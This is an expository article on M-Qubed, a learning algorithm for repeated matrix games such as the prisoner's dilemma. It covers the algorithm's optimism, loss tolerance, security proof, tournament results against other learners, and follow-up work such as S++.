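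In the prisoner's dilemma, too, the estimates start at 20. The first targets are 19.6 for mutual cooperation, 19.2 for mutual defection and 19 for being exploited. The target for defecting alone is 20, so that estimate starts to fall only when the states that follow have lost value. Like the optimistic Q-learners that Bertrand and colleagues studied, players stuck in mutual defection can come to rate cooperating above defecting and try it. If both players are cooperating and rate defecting below 12, the value of steady cooperation, neither has a reason to change. The falling estimates resemble the S-algorithm's falling aspirations, except that M-Qubed has separate estimates for different situations. Crandall and Goodrich did not prove that two copies of M-Qubed reach steady cooperation, so the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

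Some other remedies for action shadowing work only when interests coincide. Fulda and Ventura discuss one that values each action by the highest payoff it has ever produced. This favours the risky action in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would value defection at 1 and cooperation at 0.6, so the players would defect. M-Qubed's optimism fades with experience, so it doesn't permanently favour the action with the highest payoff.

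M-Qubed also explores at random, but only when it seems to be stuck. It identifies the states whose estimates are at or near the highest of any state. If it hasn't visited one of them recently (within the last four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma), it acts at random with a probability that starts at about 4% and declines over time. Two players who are cooperating therefore stop disturbing each other with random defections, while a player stuck in mutual defection still has some chance of getting out.

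### The loss tolerance

Optimism can be costly with an associate who never cooperates, so the 2011 version limits its losses. After t rounds, its accumulated loss is

loss = max(0, t × (maximin value − average payoff so far))

Payoffs above the maximin value offset those below it. If the accumulated loss ever reaches a fixed tolerance, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy in every later round.

Crandall and Goodrich set the tolerance to 500 × (number of actions) × (number of states) × ζ, where ζ is a number they drew at random between 0.05 and 0.1 for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma with ζ = 0.075, the tolerance is 500 × 2 × 4 × 0.075 = 300. A player who always cooperated with a constant defector would lose 0.2 a round relative to maximin and use up the tolerance in 1,500 rounds. Mutual defection yields exactly the maximin value, so it uses up none of the tolerance. Larger games have more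 states, so M-Qubed allows larger losses in them. If each player has five actions, the tolerance with the same ζ is about 4,700.

The learning rate has to suit M-Qubed's loss tolerance. If the estimates fell too slowly, M-Qubed would reach that tolerance while still optimistic, and if they fell too fast, it would stop trying for good outcomes too early. Crandall and Goodrich chose a rate by assuming that the player loses ζ per round and tries every action in every state equally often. It would then reach its tolerance of 300 after 4,000 rounds, having updated each of its eight estimates 500 times. For the estimates to fall from 20 to the maximin threshold of 4 in that time, the learning rate must be about 0.098. They acknowledged that real play would probably violate these assumptions. The rate stays constant so that M-Qubed can keep adapting to an associate who is also still learning.

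Before the limit is reached, M-Qubed chooses between the rule described above and a separate cautious rule. It uses the cautious rule with probability

(loss / loss tolerance)¹⁰

The tenth power keeps this probability very low at first. It is about 0.001 when M-Qubed has used half its tolerance and 0.35 when it has used nine-tenths. Crandall and Goodrich chose the exponent because it worked well enough, and they left other values to future work.

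The published formulas don't quite produce the gradual shift toward safety that this suggests. As printed, the cautious rule takes the action with the highest estimate until the loss reaches the limit, even if that estimate is below the maximin threshold, in which case the ordinary rule would already have switched to the maximin strategy. Giving the cautious rule more weight therefore makes play slightly less safe, if it changes anything, until the limit triggers the permanent switch. Parts of the accompanying text suggest that Crandall and Goodrich intended a gradual shift toward maximin. The discrepancy doesn't affect their security proof, which relies only on the final switch.

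### The security proof and its limits

Crandall and Goodrich proved in 2011 that M-Qubed is secure in every repeated matrix game, whatever its associates do. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, m is the maximin value, and L is the loss tolerance. There are two cases.

- The accumulated loss never reaches L. Then t × (m − average payoff) is always below L, so the average after t rounds is above m − L/t.
- The loss reaches L in some round. It was below L before that round, and a single round can add at most m, because the lowest payoff is 0. The loss is therefore at most L + m. From then on, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy, which earns at least m per round in expectation, so the expected loss grows no further.

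In both cases,

expected average payoff after t rounds ≥ m − (L + m)/t

The last term shrinks to zero as t grows, so the long-run average is at least m, even if the associate knows M-Qubed's strategy.

The guarantee is weak in short games. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the lower bound on the average payoff after t rounds is 0.2 − 300.2/t. Payoffs can't be negative, so the bound is uninformative for the first 1,501 rounds. It reaches 0.1 after about 3,000 rounds and 0.19 after about 30,000. A lower tolerance would strengthen the bound but leave less time to find a profitable compromise.

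The switch to maximin is permanent. If an associate exploits M-Qubed until the tolerance runs out and only then learns to cooperate, M-Qubed will still play maximin.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a best response to an associate whose strategy never changes. For example, in the common-interest game, the players get 1 for a and c, 0.5 for b and d, and nothing otherwise. The maximin strategy plays a one-third of the time and guarantees an average of 1/3. If the associate always plays c, the best response is to play a every time and earn 1. But if M-Qubed by chance plays b often enough to use up its tolerance, it will average 1/3 forever. Crandall and Goodrich point out that a larger tolerance makes this less likely.

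The proof uses only the loss limit and the maximin fallback. A program that chose its actions at random until it reached the same limit would be equally secure. The theorem therefore shows that the total loss from M-Qubed's mistakes is bounded, but it gives no reason to think that the learning rule is good.

### How the 2005 version differed

The 2005 version of M-Qubed has the same kind of state, nearly the same update and the same optimistic start as the 2011 version, but no loss tolerance. It instead chooses between two rules. One compares the highest estimate with the maximin threshold, as in 2011. Under the other, the player takes the action with the highest estimate if its average payoff so far is above its maximin value, and otherwise plays maximin. Opponents can exploit the first rule when the estimates are wrong. The second reacts slowly, because an average over a long history changes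 little from round to round.

A running score determines how often M-Qubed uses each rule. At 0, where the score starts, the player relies entirely on its estimates, and at 1 or above it relies entirely on its average. The score moves toward a rule that earns more than the maximin value and away from one that earns less. This switch is reversible, unlike the 2011 one. With the 2005 settings and prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an exploited cooperator following its estimates would raise the score by 0.0002 a round, so going from 0 to 1 would take 5,000 such rounds.

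It is also harder to analyse. If the score stays at or below 0, every loss raises it, so total losses can't exceed the amount that would bring it back to 0. If it stays at or above 1, the player uses maximin whenever its average is too low and has no further expected loss. Between 0 and 1, losses can come only from the estimate-based rule, and they push the score toward the safer rule. The score could still keep crossing 0 or 1, with a small loss each time. To rule this out, Crandall and Goodrich treated the score as a random walk and used a lemma, which they stated without proof, that the probability of finding it below such a boundary goes to zero.

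Crandall gave an argument in his dissertation later that year. He reasoned that if the probability of being below the boundary settled at some positive level, upward pushes at the boundary would keep raising the walk's average position, which would keep lowering that probability. This is more of a sketch than a proof, since a few very high values can raise the average without changing the probability. The 2011 proof avoids the problem by fixing the maximum loss in advance.

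### Tests against a seer

Crandall and Goodrich tested both versions against a "seer", an opponent with access to M-Qubed's current strategy but not to the outcome of its random choices. The 2005 test used matching pennies. The seer exploited an ordinary Q-learner indefinitely. It also exploited a version of M-Qubed that had only the estimate-based rule, but to a lesser extent. The full algorithm learned to play its maximin strategy, after which the seer could no longer exploit it.

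In 2011 Crandall and Goodrich tested M-Qubed on rock, paper, scissors and averaged the results over 200 trials. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first, then recovered to its maximin value of 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds. The tolerance in this game is between 675 and 1,350, depending on ζ, so a player who lost every round would use it up in 1,350 to 2,700 rounds.

Three variants remained exploitable throughout. One always took the action with the highest estimate and never played the maximin strategy, so the seer could predict and beat it every time it wasn't exploring. Another had no loss limit. It played maximin in most rounds, but its estimates sometimes rose above the threshold and led it back to a predictable action. The third differed from the second only in valuing the next state by its highest estimate, as Q-learning does. Its estimates were less accurate, and the seer exploited it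 more often.

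## How M-Qubed did against other learners

### Self play

In the 2005 tests, pairs of M-Qubed players learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and to take the risky action in the stag hunt. In Shapley's game, they learned to cooperate for an average payoff of 1/2 each. The Q-learners and WoLF-PHC players that Crandall and Goodrich ran for comparison earned less in all four games, though only slightly less in Shapley's.

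In 2011 Crandall and Goodrich tested learning algorithms in self play in ten games with some room for cooperation. Each match lasted 300,000 rounds, and they scored the last 10,000. M-Qubed's average level of compromise, which is 1 when payoffs match the NBS, was close to 1 in nine of the ten games. Four other algorithms had lower averages over the ten games: GIGA-WoLF, stochastic fictitious play (fictitious play with some randomness), Sarsa with random starting estimates, and CoLF, a Q-learner that switches between two learning rates.

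The gaps between M-Qubed and the other algorithms were widest in the stag hunt and the security game. In the security game, the row player can take a safe 0.84 or trust the column player and get either 1 or nothing. The column player gets 0.67 if it honours that trust, 1 if it betrays it, and at most 0.33 if the row player plays safe. The other algorithms tended to learn the safe action in both games, because the risky one looks bad until the partner has learned to cooperate.

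M-Qubed also scored close to 1 in randomly generated games with two to five actions, but stochastic fictitious play did about as well when the players' interests coincided, and CoLF did about as well when they conflicted.

M-Qubed failed only in the Offset game. Each player either claims or yields. A player gets 1 for claiming while the other yields, and nothing otherwise. The NBS is to take turns, for an average of 0.5 each. Players need to remember only one round to know whose turn it is, but M-Qubed did not reliably learn to alternate. Crandall and Goodrich blamed the way its estimates depend on one another. When they let it remember more rounds, it learned to take turns, and so did Sarsa. The longer memory slows learning, because remembering two rounds creates 16 states instead of 4.

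### The 2011 tournaments

Crandall and Goodrich then entered M-Qubed in tournaments with 16 other published learning algorithms. These included Q-learning variants (Sarsa, CoLF and Hyper-Q), no-regret learners (GIGA, GIGA-WoLF, WMA and Exp3), two forms of fictitious play, WoLF-PHC and the S-algorithm. Algorithms that needed to know their associate's payoffs were excluded, which ruled out Manipulator and SPaM. There were also no hand-written strategies such as tit-for-tat. The tournaments therefore provide little evidence of how M-Qubed copes with an associate that deliberately teaches or never changes its strategy.

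In each round-robin tournament, every algorithm played 300,000 rounds with every other and with a copy of itself. Crandall and Goodrich repeated each tournament 50 times. They also ran evolutionary tournaments, which began with equal shares of each algorithm and lasted 1,000 generations. After each generation,

new share = old share × (algorithm's average payoff / population's average payoff)

Small advantages compound under this rule. If one algorithm always earns 1% more than another, its share relative to the other grows about 20,000-fold over 1,000 generations, so an algorithm can take over the whole population without playing much better than the others.

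The table gives the results for the 12 games that Crandall and Goodrich chose.

| Game | M-Qubed's place and average payoff | Best other algorithm | M-Qubed's final population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest game | 3rd, 0.984 | WMA, 0.988 | 18.3% |
| Coordination game | 11th, 0.666 | Fictitious play, 0.938 | 0% |
| Stag hunt | 3rd, 0.620 | S-algorithm, 0.679 | 33.4% |
| Security game | 1st, 0.617 | Sarsa, 0.607 | 100% |
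| Tricky game | 1st, 0.737 | CoLF, 0.721 | 48.2% |
| Offset game | 9th, 0.163 | Fictitious play, 0.447 | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1st, 0.301 | Sarsa, 0.297 | 1.4% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 10th, 0.800 | Hyper-Q, 0.941 | 0% |
| Chicken | 8th, 0.763 | S-algorithm, 0.920 | 35.9% |
| Shapley's game | 1st, 0.551 | GIGA-WoLF, 0.496 | 100% |
| Matching pennies | 1st, 0.590 | Stochastic fictitious play, 0.558 | 38.9% |
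| Rock, paper, scissors | 1st, 0.600 | Stochastic fictitious play, 0.570 | 34.8% |

M-Qubed had the highest average payoff over the 12 games, 0.616, followed by Sarsa with 0.600 and CoLF with 0.586. Its average final population share was also the highest, at 34.2%, ahead of the S-algorithm with 24.5% and fictitious play with 18.5%. Nearly half of M-Qubed's average share comes from two games, the security game and Shapley's game, where its share reached 100%.

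M-Qubed did badly in games that reward a player for insisting on its favourite outcome until the other gives in. In the Coordination game, each player gets 1 if they settle on its favourite outcome, 0.5 if they settle on the other's, and nothing if they fail to match. Fictitious play averaged 0.938, so its partners must usually have given in, while M-Qubed averaged less than the 0.75 that two players would each get by taking turns. Battle of the Sexes rewards the same behaviour. Crandall and Goodrich had already conceded in 2005 that more intelligent players could "bully" M-Qubed, though not below its maximin value, and that it failed to reach compromises with many other learners.

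M-Qubed won in the prisoner's dilemma, but its average of 0.301 was only about a quarter of the way from mutual defection (0.2) to mutual cooperation (0.6). It would get about the same average by cooperating fully with four of its 17 partners, itself included, and ending in mutual defection with the other 13. In the evolutionary version, the learners that usually defect died out, and the S-algorithm ended with 98.6% of the population and M-Qubed with the remaining 1.4%.

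M-Qubed did better in the evolutionary tournaments than one would expect from its middling rankings in some games, because it played well with strong partners. Averaged over the 12 games, it earned more in self play than any other algorithm did. It also earned more with 13 of the 16 other algorithms than those algorithms earned with copies of themselves.

### Random games

A designer can choose games that suit an algorithm, even without meaning to, so Crandall and Goodrich also ran tournaments on 200 random games of each type, with two to five actions. They left out Hyper-Q, which was too slow in larger games. The table shows average payoffs for six of the 16 algorithms, with their places in brackets.

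| Algorithm | Common-interest games | Conflicting-interest games | Constant-sum games |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Qubed | 0.968 (1st) | 0.828 (1st) | 0.532 (1st) |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 0.964 (5th) | 0.799 (3rd) | 0.527 (2nd) |
| GIGA-WoLF | 0.965 (3rd) | 0.796 (6th) | 0.515 (3rd) |
| CoLF | 0.952 (8th) | 0.805 (2nd) | 0.500 (10th) |
| Sarsa | 0.913 (16th) | 0.784 (8th) | 0.509 (5th) |
| S-algorithm | 0.945 (9th) | 0.782 (10th) | 0.472 (15th) |

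M-Qubed came first in all three, but its lead over the next five algorithms in the common-interest games was not statistically significant. It led most clearly in conflicting-interest games, where compromise is hardest to learn. Sarsa, second overall in the chosen games, came last in the random common-interest games. Several of the chosen games reward taking risks, and random games evidently reward different things. M-Qubed ranked first in both sets, but the ranking of the other algorithms depended heavily on the games.

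In the evolutionary tournaments, M-Qubed took over the whole population in random conflicting-interest games. In common-interest games it ended with about 72% of the population, and the S-algorithm had the rest. In constant-sum games it led at first because it could exploit weak opponents, but its share began to fall after about 100 generations and was near zero by the end. As the weak algorithms died out, M-Qubed more often met GIGA and GIGA-WoLF, and it lost a little to them in each match.

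M-Qubed's loss tolerance explains why such small losses were fatal. With five actions, the tolerance is about 4,700, which is 0.016 a round over 300,000 rounds, or about 3% of an average payoff of 0.5. A constant 3% handicap halves an algorithm's share in a little over 20 generations. With two actions, the tolerance is about 300 and the handicap is at most about 0.2%, so halving the share takes about 350 generations. Crandall and Goodrich did find that M-Qubed kept a larger share when they used only two-action games. They concluded that a player who knows that a game is purely competitive should have a lower loss tolerance, but M-Qubed has no way to determine this in advance.

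### Which parts of M-Qubed mattered

Crandall and Goodrich removed M-Qubed's features one at a time to find out which were responsible for these results. The most important was optimism, which means starting with the highest possible estimates. When M-Qubed started with random estimates instead, its average population share fell to nearly zero in random common-interest and conflicting-interest games, and it had the lowest level of compromise of all the variants in self play. In constant-sum games, however, M-Qubed did better without optimism, because no compromise was possible and looking for one exposed it to losses.

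Optimism alone was not enough. CoLF also starts with the highest possible estimates and remembers the last round, but its average population share was close to zero in all three types of game. Crandall and Goodrich attributed this to CoLF's changing learning rate, which makes its estimates less accurate. The S-algorithm is also optimistic, but it can't learn a best response to a partner who won't cooperate.

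The maximin strategy mattered less than the tests against the seer might suggest. Unlike the seer, ordinary learners often can't exploit a version of M-Qubed without it. Removing the strategy halved M-Qubed's average share in constant-sum games, but lowering the learning rate over time nearly made up for the loss. The constant learning rate and the rule for when to stop exploring made little difference, if any.

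### Tests by other researchers

Crandall and Goodrich chose the games, the entrants and the settings for these tournaments. They mostly used the settings that the other algorithms' designers had published, but tests by people with no stake in M-Qubed are still better evidence. In *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games* (2010), Bouzy and Métivier tested the 2005 version of M-Qubed against 11 other players in random games with payoffs from −9 to 9.

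A player can rank highly by beating one very weak opponent. To reduce this effect, Bouzy and Métivier repeatedly removed the worst player and deleted everything the others had earned against it, until one player was left. In general-sum games with three actions and 100,000 rounds, that player was M-Qubed, with an average of 4.532. The S-algorithm came second with 4.381. UCB, which favours actions that have paid well or that it has rarely tried, came third. (UCB's average of 4.450 was higher than the S-algorithm's, but the averages cover different sets of opponents, because UCB was removed first.)

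M-Qubed came second to Exp3 in both cooperative games (7.318 to 7.340) and competitive games (−0.011 to 0.011). The margins were so small that it took thousands of games to tell the two learners apart.

M-Qubed's rank also improved as matches grew longer. After 100 rounds, fictitious play and two regret-based learners held the top three places. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, had found that ordinary Q-learning beat many newer algorithms, but did not test M-Qubed. Ordinary Q-learning came ninth in Bouzy and Métivier's general-sum tournament.

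M-Qubed ranked much lower in games with five or more actions, even with a million rounds to learn. The number of estimates it has to learn grows from 27 with three actions to 125 with five and 27,000 with 30. In a million rounds, a player with 30 actions could update each estimate only about 37 times on average. UCB and the S-algorithm, which don't keep a table of these estimates, stayed near the top.

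Bouzy and Métivier also gave other learners two of M-Qubed's features: a memory of the last round and a fixed learning rate, which gradually reduces the weight of old experience. Both features helped every learner that received them. Q-learning with both finished ahead of M-Qubed, 4.194 to 4.053, though this final ranking is based on only 18 random games.

This seems to conflict with Crandall and Goodrich's finding that a constant learning rate made little difference. The likely explanation is that Bouzy and Métivier's ordinary Q-learner lowered its rate very quickly, to 1/t in round t. By round 10,000, a new payoff moved an estimate by only a ten-thousandth of the gap between them. A fixed rate is a large improvement on that, but not necessarily on a rate that falls more slowly.

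The improved Q-learner was also worse than M-Qubed at cooperating with itself. In four well-known games, M-Qubed and the S-algorithm both earned the highest possible average in self play, including 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. The improved Q-learner scored lower in all four and averaged 2.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 2.

Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier (2011), in *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games*, used M-Qubed as part of a stronger player. They studied players that choose among several learning algorithms and let the chosen one pick the action. In their best simple design, the S-algorithm chose between UCB and M-Qubed in every round, and only the chosen algorithm learned from the result. This combination outscored M-Qubed alone in two tournaments, 4.88 to 4.74 and 5.03 to 4.57. They tried five other algorithms as the chooser, and none worked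 as well.

The second tournament also reversed the earlier result for Q-learning. Q-learning with both added features came last of six with 3.58, while M-Qubed came third. The two studies used the same kind of random games and method of elimination, but different entrants. M-Qubed stayed near the top in both, so there is much better evidence that it is a strong learner in small games than for any exact ranking.

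### Larger games and faster learners

In a repeated matrix game, only the players' history changes from round to round. In *Just Add Pepper*, Crandall (2012) extended M-Qubed and three other algorithms to stochastic games, in which the players' actions also move them from one situation to another. His method, Pepper, runs a separate copy of the learner in each situation. It gives each copy a payoff table that includes an estimate of what the player will earn later, and these estimates start high.

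Crandall tested the method on a prisoner's dilemma played on a grid, in which two players race to a set of gates. A player defects by trying to enter the nearest gate. If only one defects, the other has to take a long detour. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 1.

M-Qubed had the highest average payoff of the 12 players, 3.70, over the last 10,000 of 200,000 repetitions. A strategy that always defected came second with 3.51, and tit-for-tat was third with 3.47. M-Qubed cooperated with itself and with the S-algorithm, defected against players that were likely to defect, and exploited the one that always cooperated. But it averaged only 3.86 with tit-for-tat, when steady cooperation would have earned 5. Tit-for-tat responds to the whole previous race, and a learner that treats each position separately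 cannot detect that connection. M-Qubed also learned much more slowly than the S-algorithm.

Slow learning is a serious weakness if a partnership lasts for hundreds of rounds instead of hundreds of thousands. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014), Crandall therefore turned to algorithms that choose among ready-made strategies, called experts. Some experts propose an outcome and punish deviations from it, as Godfather does. Others go along with an outcome the partner seems to want, play a best response, or play the maximin strategy. He used 12 experts for the prisoner's dilemma.

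His main algorithm, S++, uses the S-algorithm to choose the expert. It estimates the highest payoff each expert could reasonably achieve, and considers only experts whose estimate is at least as high as its current aspiration. The aspiration starts high, so S++ tries the most promising strategies first. This is much like M-Qubed's optimism, but S++ chooses among a few complete strategies instead of building one from separate estimates for every situation. It also has a version of M-Qubed's loss limit, set at 100.

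Crandall compared S++ with M-Qubed and six other algorithms in 50 random games with three actions. One of the six was EEE++, which applies the same filter as S++ to the algorithm of Pucci de Farias and Megiddo. Over the first 100 rounds, Godfather earned the most, though not statistically more than S++, and M-Qubed earned far less. Over the first 1,000 rounds, S++ and EEE++ earned more than all the others. By the last 1,000 of 50,000 rounds, M-Qubed had caught up with them but not overtaken them.

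S++ gains this speed by using its associate's payoffs, which M-Qubed does without, to work out which outcomes to propose and how to punish. Crandall tested how accurate that information had to be by adding random errors to each player's beliefs about the other's payoffs. Even when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, S++ and EEE++ did only slightly worse and still matched M-Qubed in the long run. The performance of Godfather, Bully and Manipulator fell much more because each relies on a single outcome computed from the faulty payoffs, whereas S++ can drop a strategy that isn't working and try another.
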